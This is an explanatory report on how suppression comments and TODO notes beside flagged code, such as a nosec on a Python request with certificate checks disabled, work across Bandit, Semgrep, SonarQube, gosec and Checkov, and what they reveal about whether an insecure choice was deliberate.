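# Suppression comments and TODO notes as evidence that an insecure choice was deliberate

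## What the markers are and what a reader wants to learn from them

Programmers often leave comments in source code beside lines that they or a tool have found fault with. They use some of these comments to switch off a tool's warning and others to promise or request a repair. This report calls both kinds *markers*. When the fault is a security weakness, a marker suggests that someone saw the problem and left it in place.

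Two lines of Python show them together:

```python
# TODO: re-enable cert check later
response = requests.get("https://billing.example.com/invoices", verify=False)  # nosec
```

The call uses Requests, a Python library for fetching data over the web, to ask a server for invoices. HTTPS encrypts the traffic, but encryption alone does not establish who is at the other end. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and by default the library refuses to continue if it cannot verify that certificate. According to Requests' *Advanced Usage*, `verify=False` makes the library accept any certificate, including an expired one or one that belongs to a different host. An attacker between the program and the billing server can then pose as the server and, according to Astral's *request-with-no-cert-validation (S501)*, intercept and modify the traffic. The invoices still arrive, so nothing in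 the program's behaviour reveals the problem.

### Findings, false positives and suppressions

The `nosec` at the end of the line is meant for a static analyser, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *static code analyzer* as a tool that analyses source code without executing it. A security scanner is a static analyser that looks for weaknesses an attacker could use. Each problem it reports at one place in the code is a finding, which vendors also call an alert or warning.

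Bandit, a free scanner for Python, parses each file into a tree of calls and arguments and runs tests on it. One test, *B501*, looks for web requests with certificate checking turned off. It reports a line like the one above as a finding of high severity and high confidence under CWE-295, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Another scanner, CodeQL, has a rule for the same pattern, *Request without certificate validation*, which advises never using `verify=False`, but the Requests maintainers say it may be useful in local development or testing.

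A scanner's rule cannot settle that disagreement, because it matches the argument and ignores the situation. It flags a call to a toy server on the programmer's own laptop just as it flags a call that carries payroll data across the internet. This leads to false positives, which *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) defines as reports of a vulnerability where there is no real one. Of the 89 papers on security scanners that it reviews, over two thirds report false positives as a recurring problem for developers, nearly twice as many as report the next most common complaint, poorly presented output. Developers lose trust in a tool when they spend hours on problems that turn out not to exist.

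How often scanners flag safe code depends a great deal on the code. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Bandit and Semgrep, another widely used scanner, on Python programs that three language models had written for a benchmark called RiskyPy. Of the working programs that at least one scanner flagged, a judge rated between 39% and 52% as safe, depending on which model had written them. These figures do not carry over to ordinary code, because the judge was itself a language model and the benchmark's makers had picked tasks whose solutions tend to trigger scanners. Still, they make it quite plausible that a programmer who silences a finding has a good reason.

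A suppression is a marker that stops an analyser from raising a finding at a particular place in the code. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* that teams commonly run analysers as part of the build, the automatic process that assembles and checks a program after each change. A warning that nobody means to act on then reappears every time and buries the new ones, so analysers offer a way to silence it. Suppressions are common. Hu and colleagues counted 7,357 of them in 46 popular Python projects, about one for every six code files. These were suppressions for Pylint, which mostly checks style and code quality, so the number is not a count of silenced security findings.

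Bandit's *Configuration* guide reserves `nosec` for a line that someone has reviewed, where the issue is a false positive or "acceptable for some other reason". It also recommends adding a comment to explain why. Its example is a line that computes an MD5 hash, an old and breakable kind of digital fingerprint. The comment above the line explains that the program uses the hash only to generate unique values, that collisions are acceptable and that the data does not come from users. A later reader can check each of those claims against the code. The `nosec` on the billing call has no such explanation, but Bandit still suppresses the warning.

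### Debt that developers admit to

The TODO line has no effect on any scanner. It records technical debt, a shortcut that saves effort now but creates more work later. Most technical debt is undocumented, and a reader has to infer it from awkward code. When developers admit to it in writing, usually with a tag such as TODO or FIXME, researchers call it self-admitted technical debt (SATD). If the admitted shortcut is a security weakness, the comment is security-related SATD.

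*Reading Between the Code Lines* (Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues, 2026) collects 135 comments of this last sort from open-source C and C++ projects. One, similar to the running example, is a TODO to check whether the user has decided to allow or deny SSL certificates with errors on a site (SSL is the older name for the protocol behind HTTPS). The paper classifies it under a CWE entry for badly implemented security checks. Other comments note that the code does not yet handle a checksum, or that opening a file too late could cause a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first.

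A suppression changes what a tool reports, and a programmer can add one without admitting that anything is wrong. In a TODO, a programmer admits a shortfall but changes nothing. The two comments on the billing call sit one line apart, and the same person may well have written both at the same time. But one programmer could have written the TODO when the call was new, and another could have added the `nosec` when the team adopted Bandit.

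### Four readings of the same line

A reader who finds these two lines a year later may be looking at a false positive. The address might point to a stand-in server that exists only on test machines, with no real invoices and no hostile network in between. `verify=False` would then be harmless, and `nosec` would be used as Bandit's maintainers intended. False positives were the most common reason Hu and colleagues found when they studied several hundred warnings that developers had suppressed or declined to fix, accounting for 34.4% of cases. The warnings in that study were again mostly about code quality, and many came from student projects. In the running example, the TODO is evidence against a false positive, since developers seldom promise to fix code they think is fine.

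The risk may also be real but accepted, meaning that someone with the authority to do so has decided to live with a known weakness. For example, the billing server may sit on a closed company network and issue its own certificate, and the security lead may have judged that good enough. Vendors of scanning tools distinguish accepted risks from false alarms. CloudBees' *Triage security findings* has one status for findings that a team has decided not to fix and another for findings that it believes are mistaken. GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) introduced a label for a vulnerability that remains in the code while something outside it, such as a firewall or a network policy, reduces the risk. GitHub wanted to separate these cases from findings marked "Won't fix" and to align dismissals with companies' formal procedures for accepting risk. The billing server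 could qualify for this label because of its closed network.

The plainest reading of the TODO is that the repair is postponed. On this reading, the weakness is real, nobody has agreed to keep it, and someone means to turn the check back on. Semgrep users who mark a finding as ignored can record this case by giving the reason as no time to fix, rather than false positive or acceptable risk. In 5 of the 23 suppression removals that Hu and colleagues examined, developers had fixed the underlying problem and then removed the suppression, so the repair had only been postponed. The TODO gives no date beyond "later", so a reader can't tell from it whether anyone still intends to fix the billing call.

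The last possible reading is that someone silenced the finding to get the build through. GitHub lets a team block a proposed change from being merged until people have resolved every conversation on it, including those about scanner alerts. A programmer with a deadline would easily notice that one short comment removes the obstacle. This pressure is visible in public forums. In *Some issue cannot be resolved as "won't fix"*, a user of SonarSource's code-checking service asks how to ignore an issue because the team's change "is blocked and cannot be merged". In *How do I get rid of the security warning on my plugin?*, a June 2026 thread on the mailing list for developers of QGIS, a free mapping program, one reply suggested putting `# nosec` at the end of the line. Trimaille (2026) then suggested that the warning might come from a different scanner, and linked to that tool's instructions for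 exempting a line. The flagged code may have been harmless in both cases, and these anecdotes don't show how often people silence real weaknesses this way. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that 17 of 23 commits (recorded changes) that added suppressions added them along with new code. They interpret this as a deliberate effort to keep new warnings down, but the pattern would fit either careful review or haste.

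The billing call could be a risk accepted for the time being, a repair put off, or a finding silenced to get the build through. It could also be a false alarm, if the server is a test machine and the TODO is a leftover. More than one of these readings can be true at once, because getting the build through is a motive, while the others describe the status of the weakness. Someone in a hurry may have silenced a finding that was false anyway, or may have intended to come back and fix it.

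Practitioners already sort markers in roughly this way. One of the 72 whom Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed wrote that such notes help to show whether an issue is "a known risk being accepted", a regression (a fault introduced by a later change) or a fix still in progress. A well-written note might do that, but the one on the billing call does not. Vendors' labels are little help, since the same word can mean opposite things. In CloudBees' product, "Risk Accepted" means that the team will not fix the problem. In SonarQube, another code checker, "Accepted" is the status for an issue that somebody wants to fix later, according to SonarSource's *Editing issues*. The vendors also offer no label for "silenced to get the build through", and probably nobody would choose it if they did.

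### Did someone know, did someone decide, is the code safe?

A reader may want to learn from a marker whether someone knew about the weakness, whether someone with authority decided to keep it, or whether the code is safe. Much of the confusion over markers comes from treating these as one question, when answering one does not answer the other two.

Markers are most useful as evidence of what their author knew. In the running example, part of that evidence is in the code itself. Requests checks certificates by default, so `verify=False` cannot come about by omission. Somebody typed it, pasted it or let a tool write it. The TODO adds that its author knew the check was off and thought it should be on, but it does not show that the author understood what an attacker could do with the gap. The `nosec` is weaker evidence. Its author most likely saw a finding on that line and wanted it gone, but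 without an explanation, a reader can't tell whether they read past the first few words of the finding. All of this concerns the person who wrote the marker, who may have left the company since, and the present team may not know that the check is off.

A comment by itself is almost no evidence that someone with authority approved the choice, because anyone who can edit the file can write one. By contrast, a user needs the Administer Issues permission to change an issue's status in SonarQube's dashboard, and CloudBees limits its "Risk Accepted" status to users with the right permissions. The permission shows that the organisation had given that person the power to make the decision, though not that the decision was wise. The billing call has neither a name nor a reference to any decision, so any proof that the security lead approved it must be somewhere else.

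Finally, a reader can learn almost nothing about safety from the marker. `nosec` changes Bandit's report but has no effect on the program. Deleting both comments would leave the call as open to interception as before. The same call would be harmless if it connected to a test server on the programmer's own machine, regardless of the TODO's wording.

A suppressed scanner finding can be very weak evidence that code is insecure. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues found that between 47.6% and 61.2% of the working programs with a flag were insecure, against 45.5% to 58.0% of all working programs, so a flag barely helped to identify the insecure ones. The absence of a flag was also weak evidence that a program was secure. On another of their benchmarks, SecEvalPlus, most of the working programs failed at least one security test, and the scanners flagged no more than 5.6% of those that failed. Both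 results come from short programs that language models wrote, and a specific rule like the one for certificate checks may do better than the average. People who look at the code directly can also disagree about whether it is secure. When two experienced software engineers labelled the same 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or not, they agreed on 33.

Most of the facts that would settle the question for the billing call are outside the two lines. They include which machine the address leads to, what network the call crosses, what the invoices contain, and whether this code ever runs outside a test.

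## Reading what a suppression switches off

A reader can work out what the `nosec` on the billing call switches off more easily than whether the call is safe, because the first requires only the comment and the manual of the tool that reads it. Similar-looking suppressions can have very different effects. One may silence a single rule on a single line, while another may silence every rule throughout a thousand-line class.

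### One rule or every rule

A `# nosec` comment with no test ID silences every Bandit finding on the line. The billing call triggers two findings. B501 reports the missing certificate check, and B113 reports the missing timeout, without which the program could wait forever for a server that never answers. A programmer who read only the timeout finding and decided that a hanging script didn't matter could have typed `# nosec` and silenced the certificate finding too.

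Without the TODO, a reader could not be sure that whoever added the suppression had noticed the certificate finding. If the comment had been `# nosec B501`, Bandit would still report the missing timeout, and a reader would know which finding was meant to be suppressed.

Bandit accepts a list of test IDs after the marker, or the tests' full names. One example in its guide is a line with two faults:

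```python
assert yaml.load("{}") == [] # nosec assert_used
```

The marker silences the warning about `assert`, a statement that Python skips when it runs in optimised mode. Bandit still reports the call to `yaml.load`, which can let an attacker run code if the input comes from outside. A bare `nosec` would have hidden both the minor finding and the more dangerous one. The guide also warns that a bare marker would hide any vulnerability that somebody later adds to the line.

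A rule ID is still only modest evidence of what the author knew. It identifies the finding they were suppressing, but they could have copied it from the scanner's report without reading the description next to it.

A programmer may use a bare marker, one that names no rule, because the tool offers nothing more specific. In Python, SonarQube's `NOSONAR` marker could only silence every issue on a line until SonarQube Server 2025.4 and Community Build 25.8, which let programmers list rules in parentheses after it. A bare `NOSONAR` in older Python code is therefore no evidence of how carefully its author chose. For Java and most other languages, SonarSource still documents only the bare form, and it advises against using it because someone who wants to hide a formatting complaint may also hide a critical vulnerability.

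### How much code the marker covers

Bandit's marker goes on the line with the finding. Semgrep's *Ignore files, folders, and code* allows `nosemgrep` on the first line of the flagged code or the line before it. A bare `nosemgrep` silences all rules for that code, while `nosemgrep: rule-id` silences only the listed rules.

For the Go language, gosec (2025) uses the word `#nosec` too, with its own rule IDs. Its manual illustrates the marker with nearly the same fault as the billing call:

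```go
InsecureSkipVerify: true, // #nosec G402
```

G402 checks for bad settings in TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. According to the gosec manual, the `#nosec` marker must be on the line where the tool reports the warning. Older Go code may rely on the marker covering more than that line. An earlier edition of the manual says that the marker can apply to a whole block, and gosec's *Track both #nosec and #nosec rulelist for one violation* (2021) includes a program in which a `#nosec` above a function silences the warning about a hard-coded password inside it.

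Java programmers often use an annotation, a label that begins with `@` and attaches to a piece of code. SonarSource's *Java* explains that `@SuppressWarnings` can turn off named SonarQube rules, or all of them, across a whole method or class. In the forum thread *Rule-specific NOSONAR*, a SonarQube user wanted to silence a rule about null pointers in one place, but `NOSONAR` would silence every rule on the line, and the annotation would silence the one rule throughout the method. If no tool has flagged a dangerous line of Java, the annotation that suppressed the warning may be at the start of the method or class.

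SpotBugs, a Java checker descended from an older one called FindBugs, has an annotation of its own. An answer in the forum thread *turning sonar off for certain code* prefers it to `NOSONAR`. It can name the rule and has a field for the reason:

```java
@SuppressFBWarnings(
    value = "WEAK_TRUST_MANAGER",
    justification = "Connects only to the local test server")
```

The rule in this example comes from Find Security Bugs, an add-on for SpotBugs, and concerns code that accepts any certificate.

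Checkov inspects the files in which teams describe their cloud servers, storage and networks. These files define resources, such as a database or a storage bucket, and a skip comment inside a resource's definition covers only that resource. A comment's scope depends on the type of file, though. Checkov accepts the comment on any line of a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for packaging a program with everything it needs to run. In a list of the outside packages that a program uses, one comment can silence a known vulnerability for the entire file.

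| Tool | Form | What it silences | Where | Place for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | `# nosec` | All Bandit findings | The line | None of its own; the guide advises adding a comment |
| Bandit | `# nosec B501` | The tests listed | The line | As above |
| Semgrep | `nosemgrep` | All Semgrep rules | Flagged code that starts on this line or the next | None documented |
| Semgrep | `nosemgrep: rule-id` | The rules listed | As above | None documented |
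| SonarSource | `@SuppressWarnings("java:S2077")` | The SonarQube rules listed, or every rule with `"all"` | Method or class | None |
| SpotBugs | `@SuppressFBWarnings` | The patterns listed, or everything if it lists none | Class, method, field or other annotated element | Yes, `justification` |
| SonarSource | `//NOSONAR` | All SonarQube issues | The line | None documented |
| SonarSource's *Python* | `# NOSONAR(S5655)` | The rules listed | The line | Yes, after the parenthesis |
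| gosec | `#nosec G402 -- reason` | The rules listed, or all if it lists none | The line; in older versions also a block | Yes, after two dashes |
| Checkov | `checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_20:reason` | One check | Resource, file or line, depending on the file type | Yes, optional |

Developers may not give a reason even when a suppression comment has a place for one. The example in gosec's manual, which turns off certificate checking, leaves the reason blank. One of Checkov's own examples is a setting for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and its stated reason is "I don't care about Privilege Escalation :-O". SonarQube's newer marker for C and C++, `sonar-resolve`, requires both a rule and a comment, but the comment in SonarSource's example is "just because I can".

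Another of Checkov's examples could mislead a hurried reader into thinking that a database is encrypted. It skips the encryption check for a database on RDS, Amazon's hosted database service, and nothing in the database's definition turns encryption on. Where the reason should go, the comment has "Ensure all data stored in the RDS is securely encrypted at rest", which is worded as an instruction, like the name of a check.

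### Java annotations about types

Anyone who searches a Java project for `SuppressWarnings` will find many annotations that have nothing to do with security. Probably the most misleading is `"unchecked"`, because the word suggests that nobody has checked something an attacker might control. In fact it concerns types, the kinds of value that a variable may hold:

```java
@SuppressWarnings("unchecked")
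List<Invoice> invoices = (List<Invoice>) cache.get("invoices");
```

Here the programmer takes an object out of a cache and tells the compiler, which translates the source code, to treat it as a list of invoices. Java discards the part in angle brackets during compilation, so the running program can check that the object is a list but not that it contains invoices. The compiler warns that this part of the conversion is unchecked, and the annotation hides that warning. If the list contains something else, the program will probably stop with an error when it tries to use an item as an invoice. The annotation doesn't show whether the program validates its input or whether the invoices came over a secure connection.

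The same is true of `"rawtypes"`, which silences warnings about a list or similar container whose declaration omits the type of its contents. `"deprecation"` is less clear-cut. It silences warnings about calling a method that its makers want people to stop using, sometimes because it is unsafe. The annotation doesn't record the reason, so a reader has to look up the method.

By contrast, `@SuppressWarnings("java:S2077")` concerns security. S2077 is SonarQube's rule about database queries built from pieces of text, a common way of letting attackers insert their own commands. Only the text in quotation marks distinguishes a suppressed warning about types from a suppressed security finding. `"all"` is the least informative value, since it turns off every SonarQube rule in the method or class without identifying any.

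### When the tool and the author disagree about the comment

A suppression can have a different effect from the one its author intended. SonarQube, for example, recognizes `nosec` comments in Python files as well as its own markers. It treats any text after the marker that is not one of its rule keys as an explanation, so `# nosec: input validated upstream` silences all vulnerabilities on the line, as SonarSource points out. The developer who wrote that comment was presumably thinking of faults that depend on hostile input. If the same line also used weak encryption, SonarQube would not report that either.

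A suppression comment that names a specific test can suppress less than its author expects. SonarQube accepts Bandit's test IDs in a `nosec` comment but does not act on them, so `# nosec B501` silences Bandit's certificate finding and nothing in SonarQube. A team that runs both tools might therefore see SonarQube report a line that Bandit no longer flags. Somebody could easily respond by deleting the ID, which would silence every vulnerability that either tool reports on that line. SonarQube would still raise its other issues there, including "security hotspots", which are places where a person should check whether the code is safe.

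Two tools can also use the same ID for different rules. Many Python tools honour `noqa` comments, and SonarSource warns that `# noqa: S107` affects both SonarQube and Ruff, another code checker. In SonarQube, S107 flags functions with too many parameters. In Ruff, it is a security rule that flags passwords written into a function's default values. A programmer who wanted to silence a style warning could therefore turn off the password check without ever having seen a security finding.

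Whether a marker works also depends on its position. Semgrep accepts a marker on the line above the flagged code, but a SonarQube user complains in the forum thread *Request* that the tool silently ignores `NOSONAR` there. Multi-line statements cause more trouble. In *NOSONAR is not respected for Python multiline strings*, testworksau tried the marker in several places around a long string in SonarQube 8.9.1, and none of them worked. SonarSource staff confirmed the fault and opened a ticket to fix it. A marker inside the quotation marks becomes part of the string. These failures are fairly safe because the finding stays visible, but they can leave behind markers that have never suppressed anything.

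Bandit has had a fault that misleads in the other direction, by making a working suppression look unnecessary. The bug report *# nosec with bandit ID doesn't work properly sometimes* concerns version 1.7.6 and comments such as `# nosec: B108`, which silences a test for hard-coded temporary folders. Bandit printed a warning that it had found no such issue on the line. Another user saw the same warnings on a statement spread over six lines, wherever in the statement the marker stood. One of the warnings concerned a line that did not have the problem. Yet when this user removed the marker, Bandit failed the code with B108, so anyone who trusted the warning would have deleted a marker that was still in use.

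The person who reported the bug suspected that Bandit goes through its tests one at a time and prints the warning when a test other than the silenced one finds nothing. If that is right, the warning depends on the order of the tests rather than on the code. A reader who gets this warning can check whether the marker suppresses anything by deleting it in a scratch copy and scanning again.

Even a correctly written comment sometimes depends on a setting elsewhere to work. Semgrep now has an organisation-wide switch, still in beta, that must be on before `nosemgrep` comments take effect. Typing errors matter too, and SonarQube's rule S7632 reports malformed markers. One of its examples is `# nosec B101,`, where the only fault is the trailing comma.

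### Where a silenced finding goes

A suppression may remove a finding from view completely or only change its label. Bandit leaves the finding out of its list of results but keeps a count. The blog post *Bandit On Bandit* describes a run of the tool on Bandit's own source code in August 2024. The report stated "No issues identified", but further down it listed 10 potential issues that programmers had disabled by naming a test, and zero lines skipped with a bare `nosec`, which names no test. A reader who stopped at the first statement would have missed that there were ten findings to look into.

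Other tools keep more information about a suppressed finding. Semgrep still records the finding, with the status Ignored. Checkov lists the check as SKIPPED and prints the reason next to it, so someone who reads only the report can see, for example, that a storage bucket is open to the public because it hosts a public website. In SonarQube, a `sonar-resolve` comment marks the issue as accepted or false positive, and the issue reopens if somebody deletes the comment. In *Suppress issue in C++ source file*, a SonarSource employee described a plan to open each issue silenced by the older `NOSONAR` comment and close it again as "Won't Fix", so that it would leave a trace.

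When the finding has to travel from one program to another, it usually does so in SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. A SARIF file lists a scanner's findings, and each finding can have a property called `suppressions`. For a Go version of the billing call, it might look like this:

```json
"suppressions": [
  {
    "kind": "inSource",
    "status": "underReview",
    "justification": "billing server uses its own certificate"
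  }
]
```

The `kind` is `inSource` for a marker in the code and `external` for a suppression kept elsewhere. `justification` holds the reason. The optional `status` can be `accepted`, `underReview` or `rejected`. It describes the state of the request to hide the finding, which is different from whether anyone accepted a risk. A reviewer may accept a suppression because the finding is false, in which case there is no risk to accept. A reviewer may also reject a suppression while the comment stays in the code.

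In practice the status is often missing. gosec writes suppressions to its SARIF output only if the user asks for them, and its manual mentions only the kind and the justification. gosec takes the justification from the text after the two dashes, so a reason written on the line above doesn't appear in the report. Reasons can also get lost when markers overlap. In the 2021 program with the hard-coded password, one marker covered the function and a more specific one sat beside the password, each with its own reason. gosec recorded only the wider marker's reason until its developers changed the tool to keep both.

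The program that receives the file may also ignore the property. In *upload-sarif@v2 Doesn't support suppressions property in Sarif files*, tdonaworth (2022) uploaded Semgrep results to GitHub. One finding, about a web service that didn't limit how many requests a client could send, was marked as suppressed in the source. GitHub displayed it as an ordinary open finding, and a maintainer replied that there were no concrete plans to support suppression comments. An open alert on GitHub at the time therefore didn't show that the programmer's `nosemgrep` had failed. The security product Aikido reads the same comment and, according to Aikido's *Excluding SAST findings using comments*, labels the finding as manually suppressed by a developer. But the comment doesn't identify who or what wrote it, so it doesn't establish that a developer did.

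Finally, a team can silence a finding without leaving a comment beside the code. Bandit's configuration file can list tests to skip across a whole project. If it lists B501, Bandit won't report the billing call, whether or not the line has a `nosec` comment. Checkov has a similar command-line option, and checks skipped this way do not appear in its output. Teams can also mark a finding as a false positive in SonarQube's dashboard, but Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, notes that the issue comes back if the line moves to another class or if a second server analyses the code. This gives programmers an ordinary reason to put a suppression in the source, where it stays with the line.

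## Checking whether the suppression still covers a known finding

The code around the billing call may have changed many times since somebody added the `nosec` comment. The comment may no longer suppress anything, or it may suppress a finding that appeared long after whoever wrote the comment stopped working on the file. Bandit's manual explains what a `nosec` comment can suppress, but a reader has to run the scanner to learn what this one suppresses now.

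### Scanning with the suppressions switched off

Bandit has an option, `--ignore-nosec`, that makes it report findings on lines with a `nosec` comment. A reader can scan the same folder without the option and then with it:

```
bandit -r billing/ -f json -o visible.json
bandit -r billing/ -f json -o everything.json --ignore-nosec
```

If a finding is in the second file but not in the first, a comment is hiding it. For the billing call, the second file would list the missing certificate check (B501) and the missing timeout (B113). Semgrep's equivalent option is `--disable-nosem`. A clean report from an AI-based scanner does not replace this step. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) describes one that runs Semgrep with suppression comments in force and does not report that they hid anything.

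These options undo only comments, so both lists will omit findings from any test that the team skips in Bandit's configuration file. Pylint has a similar limit. Its `suppressed-message` check lists the warnings that comments have silenced but, according to Klocwork's *Suppressed Message*, not those that the configuration silences. This matters because 26 of the 46 Python projects that Hu and colleagues studied also filtered warnings through configuration files.

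The next step is to match each hidden finding to a marker. With Bandit this is easy, since the marker is on the same line. A Java annotation or a comment at the top of a file may be hundreds of lines from the finding, so the reader has to check that the rule it names and the code it covers match the finding. If either of two markers could be hiding the finding, deleting one in a scratch copy and scanning again will usually show which one is responsible.

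The reader then needs to know whether the finding existed when somebody added the comment. The reader can find the commit that added it in the project's version history and run the same scan on the code at that commit.

| Finding when the marker was new | Finding now | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The marker hides something its author could have seen |
| Yes | No | The suppression has become useless, because the code or the scanner changed |
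| No | Yes | The suppression may be unintended |
| No | No | The marker may never have worked, for example because it names the wrong rule |

Scanning the old code can mislead if the scanner has changed since the suppression was added. For example, if Bandit gained its timeout test after somebody added the `nosec`, today's Bandit would report the missing timeout in the old code too, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the author could have seen that finding. If the project's files record which version of Bandit the team used at the time, that version is the better choice. SpotBugs analyses compiled Java, so the reader also has to build the old code first, which can be difficult after several years.

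Even if the old and new findings match exactly, the original reason for the suppression may no longer hold. If the billing address pointed to a test server when the `nosec` was added, and somebody later changed it to the live server, Bandit would report the same B501 finding in both versions, even though the call had gone from harmless to dangerous. A reader has to check the address separately.

### How Hu and colleagues measured this for Pylint

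Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison on a large scale. They started with 281 popular Python projects and kept the 46 that showed evidence of using Pylint, which had about 6.7 million lines of code. These projects contained 7,357 suppressions, of which 3,200 were in a single project, salt. Fourteen projects had none.

For the more detailed work, they chose ten of the 46 projects at random from those with at least 30 suppressions and about 1,000 commits, leaving out tutorials and similar collections. The newest versions of these ten contained 1,873 suppressions.

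Hu and colleagues recorded each warning and each suppression as a file, a line number and a kind of warning. In the simplest case, a suppression covers a warning if all three match. But a comment at the top of a file or function covers more than its own line, so matching line numbers would miss many pairs. The researchers therefore used the Pylint option that prints every silenced warning with the line of the comment responsible, rather than write their own version of Pylint's scope rules. This gave them a map from suppressions to warnings, and they counted a suppression as useless if it had no warning in the map.

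To follow suppressions over time, they took up to 1,000 consecutive commits from each project, starting with the first commit that contained a suppression. They compared each commit with the one before it to find deleted suppressions, then added the suppressions that remained in the last commit. They used Git to trace each comment's line back to the commit that introduced it. They checked 20 of the resulting 2,146 histories by hand and found no errors.

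Suppressions accumulated over the projects' histories. In buildbot, one of the ten projects, the number rose from zero to 157. Sudden drops often had little to do with reviewing the warnings. In dgl, a single commit cut the number from 530 to 230 by deleting 199 files. Hu and colleagues examined 23 commits that removed suppressions. Of these, 9 removed the comments only in passing, during a larger change, and another 8 removed suppressions that had already become useless before the commit.

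Over 800 suppressions had a recorded lifetime of less than 309 days. This figure is a poor guide to how long a suppression normally lasts, because it counts both comments that developers removed and recent ones that were still in place when the observation ended. When developers removed a suppression, they usually did so fairly early, but other suppressions stayed for years. In August 2023, the project yapf still had suppressions from April 2015, although developers had worked on it throughout.

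### Suppressions that hide nothing

Of the 1,873 suppressions in the ten projects, 952 (50.8%) did not silence any warning. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf, but it was above half in six of the ten projects, so one or two extreme cases do not explain the overall figure. Most of the remaining suppressions hid exactly one warning, and the most that any hid was 24.

A suppression can become useless because somebody fixes the problem and forgets to remove the comment. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a comment silences a warning that the class name `code_reader` breaks Python's naming conventions. A developer then renames the class `CodeReader`, which follows the conventions, but the comment stays.

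The same could happen to the billing call if a programmer replaced `verify=False` with the path to the company's own certificate, added a timeout and left the `nosec` in place. A later reader who treated the comment as evidence of a weakness would be wrong about the current code, though the comment would still be evidence that a scanner had once flagged something on the line or a programmer had worried about it.

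But a useless suppression can also sit beside a fault that nobody has fixed. Pylint warns about code that catches every kind of error at once, since this can bury errors that the programmer never expected. The warning used to have the name and number in Pylint's *broad-except / W0703*. Pylint's developers renamed it, and the current list of Pylint messages has it as `broad-exception-caught`, with the number W0718. Several projects never updated their comments:

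```python
except Exception:  # pylint: disable=broad-except
```

Hu and colleagues found 99 suppressions that used the old name, and none of them hid a warning. Another 71 used the new name and did hide a warning. The code beside the 99 ineffective comments could be unchanged since developers wrote them and still have the same fault.

Some of the 99 suppressions may still work, because a tool can keep accepting a rule's old name even after its output uses a new one. If all 99 still worked, the share of useless suppressions would fall from 50.8% to 45.5%.

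A security finding can also disappear without a repair. Bandit's certificate test looks for `verify=False` in the call, so it may miss the problem if a programmer moves the `False` into a variable or a settings file. The `nosec` would then have nothing to suppress, but the program would still accept any certificate. A reader who gets no finding from the second scan should therefore check what the call does now before deciding that the problem is gone.

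Some tools can look for useless suppressions. Pylint's `useless-suppression` (I0021) check does this, but it is off by default, and even when it is on, Pylint treats the run as successful unless the team configures it to fail. Hu and colleagues knew of no other analyser with such an option. Bandit does warn when a `nosec` names a test that found nothing, but the warning can be wrong, as the B108 case showed. An earlier GitHub bug report, for version 1.7.5, describes another cause of false warnings. If a line contains two function calls, Bandit runs its tests once for each call and can warn even though the comment names the correct test.

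Cobbs (2025), in *RFR*, discussed a proposed Java compiler warning for unnecessary `@SuppressWarnings` annotations. The proposal included an annotation to silence the new warning, and a reviewer wanted the compiler to report that annotation too if it had no suppressions left under it. Cobbs thought this was reasonable. However, a compiler can detect unnecessary suppressions only for its own warnings, so it cannot check whether an annotation for SonarQube's rule on database queries still hides anything.

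### Findings that appear after the marker

Hu and colleagues also looked for suppressions that began to hide more warnings. At each commit that changed a file, they counted the warnings under each suppression and flagged any increase. After checking the results by hand, they had 59 cases in five of the ten projects. That is 2.7% or 3.8% of the suppressions they followed, depending on which of the paper's two totals one uses. They call these cases "potentially" unintended because one cannot tell from a count whether the person who changed the code knew about the comment.

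One case comes from a file of tests. A comment on line 15 silences the warning about using names that begin with an underscore, which Python programmers by convention reserve for internal use:

```
15     # pylint: disable=protected-access
56     actual = cleanup._get_predator_result_item(
279    self.issue._monorail_issue.open = False
```

At first the comment hid three warnings, all about `_get_predator_result_item`. A developer later replaced `self.issue` with `self.issue._monorail_issue` on many lines. This produced 56 new warnings between lines 279 and 1680, and the comment on line 15 hid all of them. The nearest was 264 lines below the comment, so a developer editing that part of the file would not have seen the comment on the screen.

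Whoever wrote the comment may have wanted this. Tests often need to access a program's internals, and someone who puts a suppression at the top of a test file may mean to allow that throughout. But the writer can't have looked at the 56 later uses, because they didn't exist yet. If the rule had concerned security, the comment would be evidence about the first three findings but almost no evidence about the others.

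In another case, a suppression that had hidden nothing started hiding a warning again. The comment was on `log_message`, a method in a class that handles web requests. It silenced `arguments-differ`, Pylint's warning that a method takes different arguments from the base-class method it overrides. Pylint had no such warning to report while the base class was `BaseHTTPServer.BaseHTTPRequestHandler`. Then a developer changed the base class to `http.server.BaseHTTPRequestHandler`, 29 lines above the comment. The method stayed the same, but Pylint now found a mismatch, and the old comment hid it.

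The likely explanation is that `BaseHTTPServer` is a Python 2 module. Pylint running on Python 3 would not find that module and would have nothing to compare the method with. If so, "unintended" is a slightly harsh description, because whoever wrote the comment named this warning on this method and may well have seen it in an earlier setup. A reader who checked only the commit just before the change would find no warning and might conclude that nobody had ever seen one. The scan of the old code should therefore use the commit that added the marker, preferably with the tools of that time.

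In 36 of the 59 cases, different people edited the file when the suppression was added and when the extra warnings appeared. The average gap between the two commits was 230.8 days, and the longest was 1,491 days, or about four years. Some cases had no gap, so some of these developers probably remembered the comment.

Wide suppressions caused most of the problems. Comments that covered a whole file accounted for 34 of the 59 cases, although they made up only 104 of the 1,873 suppressions in the newest versions. Single-line comments accounted for 4. Hu and colleagues also measured how far the newly hidden warnings were from the comment that hid them, and 969 of the 1,130 distances they list were over 100 lines. The number of warnings is less certain than this pattern, because elsewhere the paper gives the total as "at least 184".

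The 59 cases are probably an undercount, because the method detects only an increase in the number of hidden warnings. If a developer fixes one warning and introduces another of the same kind, the number stays the same, and the method misses the new one.

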